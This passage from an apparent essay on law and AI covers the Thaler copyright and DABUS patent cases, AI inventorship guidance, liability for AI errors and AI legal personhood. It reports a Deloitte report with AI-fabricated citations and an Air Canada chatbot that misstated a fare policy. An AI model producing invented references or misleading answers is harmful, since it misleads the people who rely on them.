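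The Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at what its other provisions assume about authors:

1. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
2. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life to measure.
3. When an author dies, some rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
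4. Transferring a copyright requires the owner's signature.
5. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
6. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines "lack minds and do not intend anything".
7. Wherever the Act mentions machines, the context shows that they are tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

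The sixth point depends on a view of machine minds that the court stated but did not defend. Most of the others would apply to a machine of any intelligence, because they concern families, signatures and property. The court took the seven points together as evidence of what Congress meant. It did not treat any one of them as essential, and remarked that an author need not have children or a domicile.

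The history supported the same reading. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology compared the computer to "a camera or a typewriter". The court inferred that Congress shared this understanding when it passed the Act.

Thaler also objected that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative AI systems. The court answered that people can still get copyright in works they make with AI's help, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. It accepted that people might one day build machines that do, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, but left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office. Congress may be free to solve it by changing the Act, since the court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

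### The married woman and the company

In the nineteenth century, married American women could not own the copyright in books they wrote, although the books were eligible for copyright. The D.C. Circuit gives the example of Mrs Terhune. In an 1892 dispute over the infringement of her book, the Supreme Court recognised her as its author even though, as a married woman, she could not own property.

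This example is hard to reconcile with the first item on the court's list, which said that an entity that cannot own property "cannot be an author under the statute". Three pages later the court conceded that the ability to own property "has not always been required", but it said that the present Act, read as a whole, makes being human the necessary condition.

The example also weakens one of COPE's two reasons for not listing AI systems as authors, that they are "non-legal entities" and cannot manage copyright. Mrs Terhune could not own her copyright either, but nobody concluded that someone else had written her book. The example does not affect COPE's other reason, that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the work, because Mrs Terhune could presumably have taken responsibility for hers.

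Companies, by contrast, can own property and sign contracts but cannot write. Yet under the rule on works made for hire, an employer, or in some cases whoever commissioned the work, is "considered the author" and owns all the rights. Thaler argued that this rule proves an author need not be human, and that under it he should be considered the author of the picture because the Creativity Machine was his employee.

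The court based its reply on Congress's choice to write that the employer is "considered" the author, rather than that the employer *is* the author. On the court's reading, a human creates the work and the law instantly transfers the author's rights to the employer, so if no human created it, there are no rights to transfer. The Copyright Office had made the simpler objection that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract.

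The Vioxx studies show how much this sense of "author" differs from the one journals use. Many of them listed an academic as first author, although a Merck employee had written the first draft. If the employee wrote it as part of the job, Merck would probably have been the draft's author under US copyright law.

Making an AI system a legal person would therefore not by itself make it an author under the Act. Merck, for example, is a legal person, but it can legally count as a work's author only if a human wrote the work.

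### What the Supreme Court left open

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, writes that the Court "agreed" with the government and the appeals court. This overstates what the Court did, because refusing to hear a case leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it.

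Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, had warned the Court that photographs might lose their protection. In 1884 the Court had upheld the copyright in a posed portrait of Oscar Wilde, rejecting the objection that a machine had made it, because the portrait was the product of the photographer's "intellectual invention". Thaler, however, had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, so the warning seems exaggerated. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General John Sauer, replied that the case raised no broader question about works that people create using AI.

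That broader question matters far more to researchers, few of whom want to register a chatbot as an author. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the rule requires only that the author be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, concludes that the rule will have little practical effect because it amounts to treating that person as the author in name.

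In practice, the Copyright Office has refused to register AI-generated images even when the application listed a human author, as it did with those in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several countries' rules, explains that US applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what the human contributed. The Office has registered hundreds of works on this basis. The D.C. Circuit mentioned the disagreement over *Zarya* but did not need to settle it.

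The court also did not have to choose between the person who, in its words, "created" an AI system (the developer) and the person who "used" it (the operator), because Thaler was both. The developer and operator of a commercial research agent are usually strangers, and a court would have to decide whether either had contributed enough to the text to be its author.

### DABUS in Britain

In 2018 Thaler applied for British patents on a food or drink container and on a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He named his machine, DABUS, as the inventor of both and claimed the right to the patents because he owned the machine. By his account, he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem, had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and had left it to recognise that its ideas were new.

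British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Applicants must name the person they believe to be the inventor and, if they are not the inventor themselves, explain how they acquired the right to the patent. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that Thaler had done neither, because DABUS is not a person and owning a machine does not entitle anyone to the inventions it makes. He would have lost on the second ground even if the law had allowed a machine to be an inventor.

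No one investigated whether DABUS had devised the container and the beacon. The patent office had no power to check Thaler's account, and the courts assumed it was true. Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, said the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool".

Two days later Thaler filed a form in a related application that named himself as the inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions independently and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), deputy judge Michael Tappin of the High Court of Justice found the form "obviously defective" because the attached statement contradicted it.

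Thaler complained that being open about the machine's role had left him worse off. Tappin accepted that an applicant who named himself and did not mention AI would have met no objection. The patent office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court the same. The office does not ask whether the named person was the real inventor, or whether that person exists: "We don't check the electoral roll." Journals that ban AI authors give researchers some reason to understate what an AI system did, but patent applicants have a stronger reason, because those who describe a machine's part as Thaler did lose the patent.

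Tappin suggested that a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, and said the US patent office already had one. The office withdrew its 2024 guidance less than three months later, and the replacement contains no such duty.

Thaler then sought permission to appeal. The judge refused it on 21 November 2025 in the High Court of Justice's second judgment in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), calling the grounds "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived". Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and the time limit for doing so began that day.

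### The same machine in other countries

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, held that only natural persons can be inventors. Most other countries have also refused to recognize DABUS as an inventor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that only South Africa has accepted an application naming DABUS, probably because its formal requirements are basic.

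Thaler succeeded in Germany and Switzerland by naming himself as the inventor, according to the High Court of Justice's summary of both rulings. In 2024 Germany's Federal Supreme Court accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted or caused DABUS to generate the invention. It would not accept a form that named him but said DABUS had created the invention, because that cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. Both statements could be true of the same invention, so a well-advised applicant will choose the first.

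The Swiss Federal Administrative Court went further in June 2025 and found that Thaler himself was an inventor, because he had supplied data and training and had recognised that what DABUS produced was an invention. That is hard to reconcile with his position in Britain, where he had insisted that the training was general and that the machine, not a person, had recognised the novelty. Tappin declined to follow the foreign rulings because they arose under different statutes.

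### A human willing to sign

The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, now applies to American researchers who invent something with AI. The test is conception, which means the inventor must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment.

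The guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database. Inventors may use ideas from these sources without making them co-inventors. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, and the office will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application whose sole inventor is an AI tool. A US application therefore could not claim priority from a South African filing that names DABUS as the sole inventor.

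The 2024 guidance instead used the *Pannu* factors, which courts apply to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The factors require each person to make a significant contribution, so the office asked whether one person working with AI had done so. It has now withdrawn that approach, reasoning that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor with the human. The factors still apply when two or more people work on the invention.

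In *USPTO’s “Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell” Policy*, Crouch argues that the new guidance in practice repudiates *Thaler v. Vidal*. The office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so any human close to the invention can sign the oath, and Crouch expects that someone always will. Rich and Borella (2025) see a smaller change, because both versions of the guidance rest on the same Federal Circuit decisions. In their view, a new administration has merely told examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents, much as sports officials are told which existing rules to emphasise.

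On paper, the new test is harder to pass. If a chemist designs half of a molecule and an AI agent designs the other half, the chemist has contributed significantly, which would probably have been enough in 2024. The new test requires the chemist to have conceived the complete invention, which the chemist does not seem to have done. But an examiner who presumes otherwise will not normally discover this. Crouch is right about the patent office, though his criticism applies more to how the office checks the standard than to the standard itself.

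商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the US patent office's guidance does not bind judges, who have yet to rule on its approach. Lawyers expect companies accused of infringing a patent to argue in court that it has no human inventor. The firm advises keeping the prompts. If a researcher gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find the genes that meet stated conditions, the prompt is evidence that the machine was following instructions. A researcher who asks it to find possible therapies in all the available cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

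A recent case about deck railings suggests what could happen to a patent that names the wrong people. Fortress Iron sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, but its patents had left out a Chinese co-inventor. Everyone agreed who he was, but nobody could find him, so the company could not complete the legal procedure for correcting the list of inventors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026), the Federal Circuit ruled against the company in April 2026, because a patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid if it cannot be corrected.

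IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that AI makes this problem worse. A project's records may show that several people worked on it but not that any of them conceived the invention, in which case there may be no correct name to add. Nixon Peabody's lawyers also fear that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive. So a false signature is riskier than Crouch's description suggests, at least for a patent valuable enough that someone might challenge it, though the signature is enough if nobody does.

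### Britain's rule for computer-generated works

British copyright law answers the question that Thaler raised too late in Washington. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The UK Government thinks this will usually be the person who entered the prompt when the work comes from a general-purpose AI system. The protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation.

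If Thaler had relied on this rule for his picture, he could have said that the Creativity Machine created it and still have claimed to be its legal author, since he built and ran the machine. British patent law has no equivalent rule, so he could not be the legal inventor of a container he says he did not devise.

He might still have lost, because the rule covers only original works. Since 1988 the test of originality has become whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation" and reflects their personal touch, and it is unclear how a work with no human author could pass. The UK Government doubts a court would decide that the rule can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but there is no case law on when it does apply. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which are also largely untested.

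Lord Young, the minister responsible in 1988, wanted people to be able to invest in AI "with confidence", and the government was thinking of outputs such as weather maps. Computer-generated works were expensive to produce then but now cost almost nothing, so the incentive has lost much of its purpose. In March 2026 the UK Government proposed to remove the protection for these works unless evidence of its value emerged, while keeping copyright for works that people create with AI's help. In its consultation, 78% of those who answered the relevant question online opposed keeping the protection. Many of the responses came from creators and their organisations, but AI companies did not defend the protection strongly either, and OpenAI said that it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs.

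The rule still appears to be in force. The law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* describes repeal as the government's preferred option. On 13 October 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the responsible minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which department was now in charge of the subject.

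### One laboratory's paper and its patent

Suppose the AI agent in the wrong-dose case drafted nearly all the review, and the three authors then checked every dose, corrected the errors and approved the final version. They could properly be listed as authors if they also met the journal's other criteria. In the US, however, much of the text might have no copyright. Copyright would protect passages the authors wrote or substantially reworked, and might protect a creative arrangement of the agent's material. A website could probably copy the agent's unedited paragraphs without infringing copyright.

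The practical loss might be small, because copyright never protects facts, so other researchers could always reuse the doses. The publisher has more reason to care, because if it asks the authors for an exclusive licence to the whole article, the licence may cover paragraphs in which nobody holds any rights. The authors have the same duty to correct a wrong dose whether or not copyright protects the paragraph it appears in.

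In Britain, if a technician in the university's data office entered the prompts, section 9(3) might make the technician, rather than anyone on the byline, the author of the agent's paragraphs in copyright law, even though the technician had not agreed to answer for anything.

The named author and the owner of a work can be different people in human writing too. British authors have a right to be identified, which they can waive but not transfer, so someone who writes a textbook and sells the copyright can still insist on being named as its author.

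Inventors and authors can just as easily be different people. The postdoctoral researcher might work out, in full detail, a syringe that locks at the maximum dose for a child's weight, then leave for another job before his former colleagues build it, test it and write the paper without him. He would be the inventor because he conceived the syringe, but not an author under ICMJE's rules, since he neither drafted nor approved the paper. The paediatrician who ran the trial and wrote up the results would be an author, but she should not be named as an inventor on the patent because she did not conceive the syringe.

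Laboratories that add colleagues to papers as a courtesy should be careful about doing the same with patents. A guest author makes a byline misleading but doesn't make the findings less sound. If the laboratory names the paediatrician as an inventor out of politeness, it will have to correct the patent, and may lose it if it cannot.

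## Who pays when AI-assisted work is wrong

In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report that cited nonexistent books. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee. Researchers who publish a paper with invented references usually risk only professional sanctions, but Deloitte's client had paid for the work and could ask for money back.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

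In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who do not meet their obligations. One of Deloitte's tasks was to compare the system's computer code with the law.

Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors in Deloitte's report and alerted the media. According to Accounting Times, Rudge found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, and Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* first reported them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the questions it received from a journalist on 22 August. Deloitte had attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and a law journal article to Carolyn Adams that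 nobody could find. It had also given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Fortune adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

According to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, the employment department had agreed that Deloitte could analyse the code with a tool based on ChatGPT, which ran on the department's own licence and cloud account. Deloitte said its staff had also used generative AI shortly before delivering the report, for two jobs that they regarded as publishing tasks. They asked it to shorten a summary of a court case, and they gave it their source list and draft citations so that it could complete the citations in the right style. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had introduced errors into the citations.

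The department had not agreed to these two uses. Deloitte told the finance department that it had told its client what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI, and asked it to correct the record. Deloitte's list of revisions includes adding the agreed use to the methodology, so the original report had left out even that. The list includes no similar addition for the citations or the court case.

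Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 price. Her reasons were that the payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

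The contract made this a relatively easy claim, because the department did not have to prove that the errors had cost it anything or that a particular person had been careless. The department's first reason would have applied equally if a consultant had made up the references. Deloitte's in-house tool used OpenAI's models, but in the released letters the department asks only Deloitte for money.

In early September, Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The difference between these accounts hardly mattered for the refund, since the report was below standard either way. It would matter much more to someone suing for negligence, who has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care.

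### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his application. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the page with the correct policy.

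Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In February 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners sets out the five things the tribunal had to find:

1. **Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.** He was a customer asking the company about its own fares, so it could expect him to act on the answer.
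2. **The statement was untrue or misleading.** The chatbot had described the refund policy wrongly.
3. **Air Canada made the statement negligently.** The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. **Moffatt relied on the statement.** Air Canada argued that he could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.
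5. **Moffatt lost money as a result.** According to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, he received C$650.88 in damages.

The case is famous for the tribunal's response to Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". This was the tribunal's reading of what the argument implied, although commentators often report that Air Canada made the claim in those words. The argument would have been poor even if a human had advised Moffatt, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) therefore describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier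 cases about pre-programmed tools.

German courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case against two doctors whose company's chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and ordered the false claims to stop, but allowed an appeal. In May 2026 a Munich court granted an injunction against Google over AI-generated summaries that confused the plaintiffs with other companies, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

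DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning even if they took reasonable care. That goes further than Moffatt, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless. The Hamm decision isn't a precedent for damages, because the court only ordered the company to stop.

### When the AI system is a defective product

Moffatt had to show only that the airline was careless with its own website. Someone who blames the developer of an AI system may have to show that the developer built or tested it carelessly, and the developer will hold most of the evidence. Product liability law removes part of this difficulty, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

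The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, contains the EU's new rules. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new directive covers products that reach the market after that date, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. A research agent launched in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

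The new directive expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not escape liability just by printing "check all outputs" under every answer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" also remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

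The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product is defective if the developer does not comply, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions. In technically complex cases, where full proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

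The directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for loss of data, unless they use it for work at all. Companies and government departments cannot claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss, so neither Deloitte's client nor Moffatt would have had a case under the directive.

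### Is wrong information a defective product?

An error in a medical paper can injure somebody, so it could cause the kind of damage the directive covers. But one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its rules, follows a case about horseradish in stating that information is not a product.

On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag, under the 1985 product liability directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium that carried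 it. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable, although the reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion thirty years earlier, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The judges held that a physical book may be a product but the ideas in it are not, and they feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. They cited earlier decisions, including one in which a nursing student who had injured herself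 with a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook also lost against the publisher.

The enthusiasts' better argument was that courts already treated aeronautical charts as products. A pilot who flies into a mountain missing from a chart can sue the chart's maker without proving carelessness. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also resemble a compass when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

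A published paper with a wrong dose looks much more like the encyclopedia or the newspaper than like a compass, while the agent that produced the dose looks more like the compass. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) draws this distinction with a new version of the horseradish case, in which a social media user writes that a poultice should stay on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform's AI only shows the post to other people, the platform is in the newspaper's position. If the AI composes the recipe from several sources and comes up with eight hours, the software's own operation has caused the injury, and the exemption for information does not apply.

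I find this reading persuasive, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it. A research agent also does both, passing on some figures unchanged and calculating or rewording others, often within the same table. A court would have to find out which process had produced the harmful figure, so the agent's logs would be important evidence.

### California's AB 316

While the EU directive changes what an injured person has to prove, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removes one possible defense. When someone alleges that AI harmed them and sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the advocacy group EPIC, which describes it as a rule for businesses. But its wording covers any defendant, so it would also apply to a university or a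 researcher working alone.

The law does not make anyone newly liable, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. If a laboratory's agent changed a figure, the laboratory could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody had reason to expect the error because the agent had copied ten thousand earlier figures correctly. The two arguments are similar, and a good lawyer will probably turn the first into the second. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) gave unforeseeable behaviour as a reason courts might struggle with AI cases, but the law leaves that difficulty largely in place.

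The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence anyway. It still advises companies to state in their contracts who is responsible for what.

### Terms of service

Most researchers accept the developer's terms of service rather than negotiate such contracts. Under these terms, the developer typically does not guarantee that the output is accurate, tells users to check it, and limits its own liability if something goes wrong. Some terms also require business customers to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues over the customers' use of the system.

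Terms like these can move much of the cost of an error from the developer to the operator, but they do not normally bind a patient who never agreed to them. The EU directive explicitly bars a developer from using a contract to limit or exclude what it owes a person injured by a defective product.

In the United States, federal law might eventually override some of these arrangements. The European Law Institute lists two Senate proposals on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. The other, a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, began circulating in March 2026. Neither had become law by June 2026, when the institute published its list. American claims therefore depend mostly on state law, which varies, though the institute notes that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

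### The responsibility gap

Negligence depends on what someone could have foreseen. We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns may come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, neither seems to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

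Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think the gap widens when agents create other agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. To write it, the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked only for a report and did not know about the copying. The developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

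Some people would close the gap by making AI systems legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang reject this and propose a way of tracing the harm back to human choices. A court would examine three features of the AI system, each of which stands in for something it would look for in a person:

- **What the system was pursuing** stands in for intent.
- **What it could predict** stands in for foresight.
- **What safeguards it had** stand in for the standard of care.

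The court would then draw a graph of how the people, organisations and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility among those who developed, adapted, deployed and used the system.

In the wrong-dose case, the first feature would reveal little, since nobody wanted the agent to harm a child, but the other two would be more useful. The laboratory would bear more of the responsibility if the agent had marked the figure as uncertain and the laboratory had turned off such alerts. The developer would bear more if it had never built a check for doses ten times higher than those in the other trials. But the method cannot determine how many safeguards are enough, so judges would still have to decide that, as they do with cars and medicines.

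I also think the argument overstates the gap, because it doesn't distinguish between predicting a particular error and predicting that some errors will occur. A researcher who knows that an agent invents 2% of its references can't predict which ones will be invented, but can easily predict that some will be, and that is normally enough to create a duty to check. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, people injured by an animal sue its owner or keeper.

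Strict liability is meant for cases where nobody is to blame, and the EU directive applies it to unexpected behaviour. A gap remains if the developer and the operator both took reasonable care and the victim lost only money. The victim then bears the loss, as people do after many accidents that don't involve AI.

### Who pays for the wrong dose?

In the wrong-dose case, a child received ten times the right dose after a hospital doctor relied on the laboratory's paper. The family could make several claims, and their outcomes would vary by country.

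**The hospital** is probably the easiest to sue, because its doctor was treating the child and clearly owed the child a duty of care. The family would argue that a competent doctor would have checked such a high dose against a standard reference. The hospital would reply that the doctor had reasonably trusted a peer-reviewed paper. That argument is more convincing for a rare drug than a common one.

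**The authors and their university** are harder to sue. The statement was false and the child was harmed, but the other steps in *Moffatt* are less straightforward. Air Canada was answering its own customer, whereas the authors had never heard of this child, and the doctor, not the child, relied on their table. A court might still find that people who publish doses for children owe a duty to the children who will receive them, since a careless error in such a table is likely to injure a patient. *Winter* does not settle this, because the mushroom enthusiasts sued only the publisher.

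The family would also have to show carelessness. This should not be difficult if nobody had compared the table with the original trials. In California, the university could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. The claim would probably fail if the postdoctoral researcher had checked every figure and the misprint was in the original trial report. The university would usually pay for its employees' negligence, so the three authors might pay nothing themselves. The EU directive would not help the family with this claim, because it does not cover negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the EU withdrew it in 2025.

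**The journal's publisher** is unlikely to pay. Under *Winter* it had no duty to check the table, and under the Krone-Verlag judgment the article is not a defective product.

**The developer** could be liable in the EU even if it was not careless, as long as the agent reached the market after 9 December 2026. The European Law Institute gives a similar example in which a hospital uses an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as free of cancer. When deciding the developer's liability, the system is treated as a product, while the hospital's interpretation of the output is a service. The child in our case could likewise claim against the developer, even though the laboratory, not the family, bought the agent.

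The family would argue that an agent sold for reviewing drug trials is defective if it misplaces decimal points. The developer would argue that it sold the agent to trained researchers, who could be expected to check doses. A warning in the manual would not be enough on its own to protect the developer, and the court could order the developer to disclose its test results. If the agent had correctly copied a misprint from the trial report, the family would have a much weaker case, because the agent would have passed on somebody else's information.

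Causation would probably be the main difficulty. The European Law Institute warns that causation can be hard to establish when software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision. This case involved at least two such decisions, the authors' to publish the table and the doctor's to prescribe from it. A court might conclude that the child was injured by a published article, which is information, rather than by the software. But if the family established that a defect in the agent caused the injury, the authors' and doctor's failure to notice the error would not reduce what the developer owed.

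After the family has its money, the defendants may argue over who should bear the cost. Suppose the university pays $2 million and then tries to recover some of it from the developer. If the laboratory's subscription costs $3,000 a year and the terms of service limit the developer's liability to one year's fees, the university may get back only $3,000, even if the agent's design was the main cause of the harm. Where the law lets one defendant claim from another, a hospital that had paid the family could seek a larger share from the developer because it never accepted those terms.

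## Proposals to make AI systems legal persons, and laws against it

In the wrong-dose case, the family could sue the university, the hospital or the developer, but not the agent that misread the dose. Some legal scholars would change that by making certain AI systems legal persons. Legislators in several US states have passed laws to prevent this.

### How a company becomes a person

The law already recognises some persons that are not human, and most proposals for AI borrow from company law. Founders create a company by filing documents with a public registry. The company then owns its own property. If it owes £1 million and has £200,000, its creditors can normally take the £200,000 but not the shareholders' houses. The law counts certain people's acts as the company's, so a contract that a director signs binds the company. Anyone the company harms can sue it by name at a registered address,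 even if the employee who made the mistake has left.

Punishment fits companies less well. Mukherjee and Chang recount how US courts came to attribute employees' acts and senior officers' intentions to the company. Lawyers still argue about whether fines can deter companies, which can't be imprisoned.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* calls companies "fictional" persons, meaning that they are real but created by law. According to the paper, a fictional person is always an arrangement among people. For example, New Zealand's law on the Whanganui river set up bodies of Māori and government representatives to act for the river. The paper regards that organisation, not the water, as the legal person. A legislature could likewise create an organisation with rights and duties concerning an AI system, but the software would still be an object.

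Human beings have a different kind of legal personhood, which the paper calls legal identity. Governments recognise it, usually by registering a birth, but do not create it. A court can dissolve a company that exists only to evade taxes, but it cannot end the legal identity of the company's director. Legal identity also brings rights that governments may not remove for convenience, such as freedom from slavery.

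### Some rights without the rest

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) compares two theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, anything with a legal right or duty is a person. This is awkward because cruelty laws arguably give animals rights, yet US courts refuse to treat animals as persons. Under the legal scholar Visa Kurki's bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate powers, protections and burdens, such as making contracts, owning property and being liable for harm, and no single item is necessary or sufficient. A baby can sue through a guardian but generally cannot be liable for harm it causes. Enslaved people had the burdens without the protections, since courts punished them for crimes while the law treated them as property.

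Under the bundle theory, a legislature could give an AI system a bank account and a duty to pay damages, but no right to vote or marry. Roman law did something similar for slaves without making them legal persons. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a slave could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. Creditors could sue the master for debts up to the value of the fund, or for the full amount if the master had ordered the deal.

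### Europe's electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of compensating people for damage done by robots. One was to treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that the purpose was to have somebody owe the victim money when nobody could trace the robot's action to a particular human's fault, not to give robots human rights.

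In 2018, 285 political leaders, AI researchers and other experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's proposal to make robots legal persons. They found it "highly counter-intuitive" to call machines persons when machines lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. This is a weak objection to a status modelled on the company, because a company has no self-awareness either. Their better objection was that the proposal confused two kinds of personhood. A company can be a person because people direct it and speak for it, whereas the Parliament seemed to want the robot itself to hold the duties.

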